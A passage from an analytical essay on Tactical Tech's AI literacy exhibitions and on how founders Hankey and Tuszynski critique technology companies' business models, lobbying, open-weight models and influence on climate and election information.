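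"Everywhere, All the Time" started in April 2024, slightly before "Supercharged by AI". IFLA describes it as its own initiative, while Tactical Tech presents it as one of its exhibitions. It is for teenagers and covers AI as one part of digital life. Tactical Tech's *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* credits 300 young people and 100 educators with helping to develop the exhibition. The EU-funded project behind it identified surveillance, online relationships and mental health as important issues for young people. Schools and libraries get posters, activities and a guidebook for educators, and Tactical Tech's *Translations* lists ten languages. So much consultation should have made the material relevant to teenagers, but there appear to be no published results on what they learn from it.

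"Hello AI!" is an introduction for the general public and is broader than "Supercharged by AI", which is mainly about what criminals and political campaigns can do with the technology. It also covers the hidden labour behind AI, its environmental impact and people's dependence on large technology companies, which brings it closer to critical AI literacy. The package has 13 posters, two interactive books, workshop outlines and a version of the Data Detox material, according to Tactical Tech's *In The Loop July 2026* (2026).

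Tactical Tech's *In The Loop, June 2026* (2026) announced the Romanian edition of "Hello AI!", which the Romanian non-profit Asociația Techsoup translated and hosted. A library in Tainan, Taiwan, scheduled a small version for 4–22 November 2026 as part of a programme for older adults, with a reading corner and two discussions, according to Tactical Tech's *In The Loop August 2026* (2026). Older adults are a sensible audience, given how interested older visitors were in the European libraries. Tactical Tech does not seem to have published any results for "Hello AI!" yet.

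With "Supercharged Human?", Tactical Tech is trying to reach teenagers through the adults around them. Its partners are Save the Children Italy and Savoir Devenir, a French media literacy non-profit. The material is for teachers, youth workers, librarians and parents, and consists of a multilingual "playlist" of educational resources, a field guide to critical AI literacy for educators, and a toolkit for adults and young people to use together. It is part of a two-year EU co-funded project that started in 2025 and covers 12 countries.

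Tactical Tech says the question mark in *Supercharged Human?* is there to question the idea that AI can "supercharge" people. The project's stated aim is to help teenagers use AI critically and exercise their digital rights. Divina Frau-Meigs of Savoir Devenir wants to give them "a sense of choice" about a technology they were born into. An honest conversation with a teacher or parent may well suit teenagers who are tired of warnings, but the project's own introduction is largely another list of warnings, about environmental damage and the loss of privacy, creativity and social skills.

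It also dismisses as hype the claims that AI systems are generally smarter than humans, that AI is the new frontier for creativity, and that AI is inevitable. The first is at least partly a factual question, and the answer keeps changing as the systems improve. Teenagers who use AI every day will notice if adults dismiss that question.

In July 2026 Tactical Tech still described the resources as "coming soon", and in November it was announcing the project on its homepage. It has not published any results yet.

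## What the founders argue about technology companies and AI

Hankey and Tuszynski blame technology companies for most of the harms their exhibitions show, and did so long before chatbots became popular. Hankey talks mostly about how companies design their products and what the public needs to understand, while Tuszynski is more concerned with who owns the products and who gets to describe them.

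### Business models and ideal users

In her interview with the Goethe-Institut, Hankey said that digital technology had not strengthened democracy as many people expected when Tactical Tech began, because business models that build up assets for a few companies had shaped today's dominant technologies. Her main example was advertising. A company that sells its users' attention has good reason to profile their behaviour and emotions, and to write algorithms that keep them looking. But advertising can't be the whole explanation, since Tuszynski notes in *hello ai*, an essay apparently from 2025, that people give AI services subscription fees as well as data.

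Hankey also thinks companies design for imaginary people in an ideal world. A company might build WhatsApp to connect people without considering that some would use it for political manipulation. Another might design live video for birthday parties and not consider that somebody could broadcast a violent crime. She sees the same fault in machine learning, where developers feed algorithms biased data and the algorithms amplify the bias. She proposes designing for "society as user".

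She did not describe a method, but her messaging example suggests what one would involve. Forwarding a message to hundreds of people at once is convenient for the sender, so a test with individual users would not reveal a problem. The harm appears only when a false rumour reaches a whole town. Designers would therefore have to test the feature on large groups. Somebody would also have to decide how much convenience to give up for safety, which is a political decision that people in a society will disagree about.

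Hankey and Tuszynski had made a broader version of this argument together in *Efficiency and Madness*, a November 2017 essay for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation. They examined "technofixes", attempts to solve social, environmental or political problems with technology. One was Lenddo, a micro-credit platform that judged borrowers without bank accounts by their Facebook profiles, browsing history and phone location. The founders warned that people whose friends had bad debts would find it harder to borrow, and that borrowers might stop voicing political opinions online. They cited no cases of either, but the example illustrates what they call "issue-blindness": people working on poverty overlook what their solution does to free speech. They accused both NGOs and companies of this.

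In the essay, the founders also expect the largest companies to stay dominant, because a service with more data works better and attracts more users, who supply more data. Competition authorities can block a merger, but in the founders' view competition law can't break up a monopoly on knowledge. They are less careful about individual companies. They call 23andMe "Google-owned", which overstates Google's control of the company, as does the text for the map of Alphabet.

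The tone is milder than in much of Tuszynski's later writing. The founders wanted a "constructive critique" that avoided both enthusiasm and despair, and they praised Google for letting users see some of the data it held on them. They offered no overall solution, but they insisted that society shouldn't leave these questions to technologists and called for philosophers, political scientists and human rights lawyers to work on them too.

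They also argued that policy would not move fast enough to solve some of the problems. Hankey later used this argument to justify Tactical Tech's teaching. She told Exner that people could not wait for decision-makers to change the system, and that they "cannot comment on something they don't understand". She wants to reach millions, and believes real progress will only come when schools add the subject to the curriculum. But governments usually decide what schools teach, so her plan still depends on those decision-makers.

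### Replacing the word "AI"

Tuszynski told Exner that technology companies dictate how everyone talks about technology, and that people discuss AI as if somebody had found it in a cave and given it to the public. He suggested replacing the term "AI" with what it stands for, which is products of international corporations, backed by large language models and immense computing power. In his essay, he recommends talking about "company A that owns tool B".

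After the substitution, "Schools must prepare children for AI" becomes "Schools must prepare children for the products of OpenAI, Google and a few other companies." The facts are the same, but the new version names companies that can be held responsible. What sounded like sensible advice about the future now sounds like a sales pitch, and a parent might want to know who is paying for the lessons, whether the school could choose a different product and what happens to the children's data.

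The substitution works less well with "AI will replace translators." Changing "AI" to "company A's software" still leaves out the publishers who decide to stop paying translators. Tuszynski himself sees a similar gap, in that naming the company lets its investors escape blame, though they stand to make the most money.

The test is useful for claims about what people must accept or prepare for, but it can't settle what AI systems are able to do. Whether software can translate a novel, for example, doesn't depend on who owns it.

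Tuszynski objects to phrases like "AI can do that", but they are hard to avoid. In the next paragraph he writes that "AI can automate processes", and the title "Supercharged by AI" has the same problem. He also wants people to ask who is promoting AI as inevitable, but says in the same essay that it is "here to stay" and will become as ubiquitous as computers. These positions are compatible if he means that the technology will stay but its present owners need not, though he doesn't say so.

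In *Different colours of fur*, Tuszynski (2025) applies the same thinking to how climate groups should choose digital tools. He tells them to consider economic, labour, cultural, political and ecological costs. An eight-part checklist includes who owns and funds a tool and how the group would cope if it failed. He admits that few tools will meet every requirement.

He also calls AI "corporate software as a service" and claims that it can only reproduce patterns from its training data. That claim has turned out to be wrong, because AI systems have now proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. His argument about ownership doesn't depend on it, and if anything, control of AI matters more when the system can do original work.

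### The comparison with tobacco, oil and plastics

Tuszynski told Exner that technology companies, like the oil and plastics industries, lobby, try to influence scientific studies and water down criticism. He said NGOs and schools "absorb the damage", and compared them to the companies' "post-market research departments", which point out risks long after the product is on sale.

Tuszynski, in *Regulate me, please*, an essay from June 2026, worked out the comparison in more detail. He took five strategies of tobacco and food companies from Stuart Gillespie's book *Food Fights* and looked for equivalents among technology companies. These are some of his examples:

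| Strategy | Tobacco and food | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute and doubt | Funding sceptical scientists, blaming consumers for overeating | Playing down research on teenagers' mental health, blaming users' "poor digital habits" |
| Distort and deceive | Coca-Cola presenting obesity as a lack of exercise | Using vague terms such as "responsible AI", lobbying against privacy and competition law |
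| Distract and deflect | PepsiCo donating to anti-hunger projects | Funding digital literacy programmes and AI ethics boards |
| Disguise | Lobbying through supposedly independent research councils | Microsoft funding a group that organised letters of support during its 2001 antitrust trial |
| Dodge | McDonald's avoiding UK tax through Luxembourg | Apple's tax arrangements in Ireland |

He calls this a back-of-an-envelope exercise and says somebody should do it properly. Its main weakness is that he began with a list of tactics and searched for matches. The same search would probably find matches among banks or airlines, because most large industries lobby and many avoid tax. He partly concedes this, but replies that technology companies use these tactics on a larger scale.

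His one piece of direct evidence is also weaker than it looks. He quotes Tim Kendall, whom he describes as Facebook's director of monetisation at the time, telling a US congressional committee in 2020 that "we took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook". Kendall had left Facebook years earlier, and his admission, though serious, was about making the product addictive, not about disputing science or lobbying.

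*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Abeba Birhane and six colleagues, provides better support. They identified 27 ways in which companies influence AI regulation. Tuszynski came across the study while making his own list and was shocked by how much their findings overlapped with his.

Tuszynski thinks technology companies collect enough personal data to tailor their influence to each individual, which tobacco companies could never do. People now also confide in chatbots, and he calls AI "the Intimacy Machine, formerly the Attention Machine".

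He doesn't expect regulation to be enough. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was supposed to change business models that rely on collecting personal data, and he sees little sign that it has. He wants campaigners against technology companies to form coalitions with those working on tobacco, oil, food and pharmaceuticals. He thinks there are now too many organisations with too narrow a focus, which makes them easy for large companies to dominate.

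### Closed systems and open weights

Tuszynski said in the interview with Exner that tools can never be democratic if their makers give nobody access to the algorithms and data. He thinks democratic institutions waste their time arguing over which "black box" is better when they could be deciding what technology a democratic society needs.

Both founders draw on Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology who distinguished in 1964 between authoritarian and democratic technologies. Nuclear power, which needs central control, is a common example of an authoritarian technology, and solar power is a common example of a democratic one. In 2017 Hankey and Tuszynski used Mumford's phrase "magnificent bribe" to describe people giving up their data in exchange for free or cheap services. They thought then that the course of technology was still undecided. Tuszynski has since suggested that AI may be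 "inherently authoritarian", in which case no amount of regulation could change its nature.

But he adds that regulation will fail as long as AI depends on a gap between those who control it and those who only use it. If closing that gap would help, the problem is who owns the technology, and laws can change that.

Tuszynski has three objections to treating open-weight models as an exception to the black box. Developers of these models publish the weights, the trained parameters that determine a model's output, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without sending data to the developer. His first objection is that the companies don't publish the training data and rarely publish the code. The second is that people who run a small model at home will soon want a bigger one and end up renting space from a cloud company. The third is that the models come out of the same corporate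 system and are trained on what he calls "stolen datasets".

The point about training data is mostly fair. An outsider with only the weights can test a model but can't check what went into it. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that has released its OLMo models with their training data and code. The claim that users will always want something bigger is a guess, and Tactical Tech's own project is evidence against it. The designers of "Supercharged by AI" used Stable Diffusion because they could run it on their own machine and keep its settings unchanged.

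Tuszynski (2023) wrote in *There Is Plastic In The Clouds* that open technology is potentially less harmful and more accessible, but that this is far from enough to make it democratic.

### Climate and elections

Hankey has compared data problems with environmental ones for over a decade, but she has changed her preferred remedy, or at least her emphasis. In 2015 she and Ganesh hoped that enough people choosing different services would push companies and regulators to act. In a 2025 Taipei Times op-ed, she and Lili Fuhr of the Center for International Environmental Law proposed applying the "polluter pays" principle to technology companies and advertisers.

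The founders began their argument with the 2024 floods in Valencia, when people doubted real photographs because AI could have produced them. They argued that a few companies fill the information people rely on with misleading material, and that the sources can be traced, as with environmental pollution. They called the EU's recent digital laws "vital first steps", but noted that enforcement stops at Europe's borders.

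The proposal would also address Tuszynski's complaint that NGOs clean up at their own expense. But it is much harder to apply to information than to river pollution. A regulator can measure the chemicals leaving a factory, but there is no agreed unit for misleading posts, and someone would have to decide which posts count. Hankey and Fuhr say that freedom of expression includes a right to accurate information, but they do not say who should decide what is accurate.

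Tactical Tech's *The RePlaybook*, a field guide that Hankey edited and launched in September 2025, is more practical. It brings together 30 organisations and practitioners to help campaigners and journalists deal with misleading information about the climate. In it, Hankey mainly argues that people from different sectors should work together, which would also cure the issue-blindness she and Tuszynski described in 2017. The book includes advice on using AI to analyse climate debates, on stronger regulation and on running independent digital tools.

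The founders' work on elections is about profiling. Tactical Tech's Influence Industry Project studies how technology shapes opinion during elections. For a 2022 exhibition, the organisation made the graphic "Your Crisis Profile", which showed how data companies use personal data to predict people's reactions to different crises. Tuszynski thinks these companies exploit growing polarisation.

He returned to the subject in a 15-minute talk in June 2026. There seems to be no public recording or transcript, but according to the Neocypherpunk Summit's abstract, *Politics of Gen AI* (2026), he planned to discuss AI-driven profiling that can shape opinion without paid advertising, and to ask who controls AI.

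Researchers can collect political advertisements and work out whom they target, but if a chatbot nudges a voter in a private conversation, there is no advertisement to collect. This makes the influence harder to detect, but also harder to prove, and the abstract gives no evidence of how strong it is.

### Is it the user's job?

When an organisation teaches people to manage their own data, it may make them responsible for harm that companies cause. Tuszynski comes close to making this objection himself. He lists blaming users and funding digital literacy programmes among the industry's tactics, and he told Exner that teaching media skills is "an attempt to repair broken tools".

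Hankey replies that people need to understand technology to have a say in it. This is a good defence of the map of Alphabet or "Hello AI!", which are about companies and their power. It is less convincing for the Data Detox Kit, which largely helps people change their own settings and habits. Tuszynski doesn't explain how his organisation's literacy work differs from the programmes he criticises. He could point out that Google and Meta are not among its listed funders, but this independence doesn't by itself take the burden off the user.

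It is also doubtful that AI literacy gives anyone much power. A visitor who understands exactly how a company trains its models still can't make the company open its files. The founders accept this, and in 2017 Hankey and Tuszynski praised strategic lawsuits, such as the Austrian student Max Schrems's successful privacy case involving Facebook. Tuszynski now calls for democratic oversight as well as antitrust measures.

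Tuszynski nevertheless has reason to believe in education, because he saw one political order collapse at the end of the Cold War. He attributes the collapse to thousands of small actions and sacrifices, and he learned from that time never to underestimate self-education. He also admits that nothing coherent and better replaced the old order. He does not explain how people who have seen a poster in a library come to join the coalitions he wants.

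### Working with companies

The founders differ most in how they approach the industry. Hankey told the Goethe-Institut that technology is "sometimes great" and "sometimes terrible", and she wants designers to do better. Tuszynski said closed systems "are never going to be good". In practice, the two positions lead to similar work. Tactical Tech's *In The Loop January 2026* (2026) advertises a training course called "To AI or Not to AI?" and advice for organisations writing AI policies, both of which allow that a client may use AI.

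Hankey has also worked for Google, one of the companies they criticise, as a technology design ethics consultant, according to her profiles on Tactical Tech's staff page and in its *Climate Influence and the Information Ecosystem* (2026). Neither profile gives dates or describes the work, and she did not mention it in her interviews with Exner and the Goethe-Institut. The job fits her view that better design methods would prevent harm. But Tuszynski considers company-funded ethics boards a distraction, and an outside consultant can be one too. Without knowing what she advised and what Google did with the advice, it is impossible to tell whether she changed anything.

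In these essays and interviews, neither founder discusses the risk that people could lose control of an advanced AI system. Tuszynski mentions a "disturbing likelihood of Armageddon" only in passing, as part of the story people tell about AI. He worries that companies have too much control over the technology, while researchers who study loss of control worry that companies may not have enough control over it.
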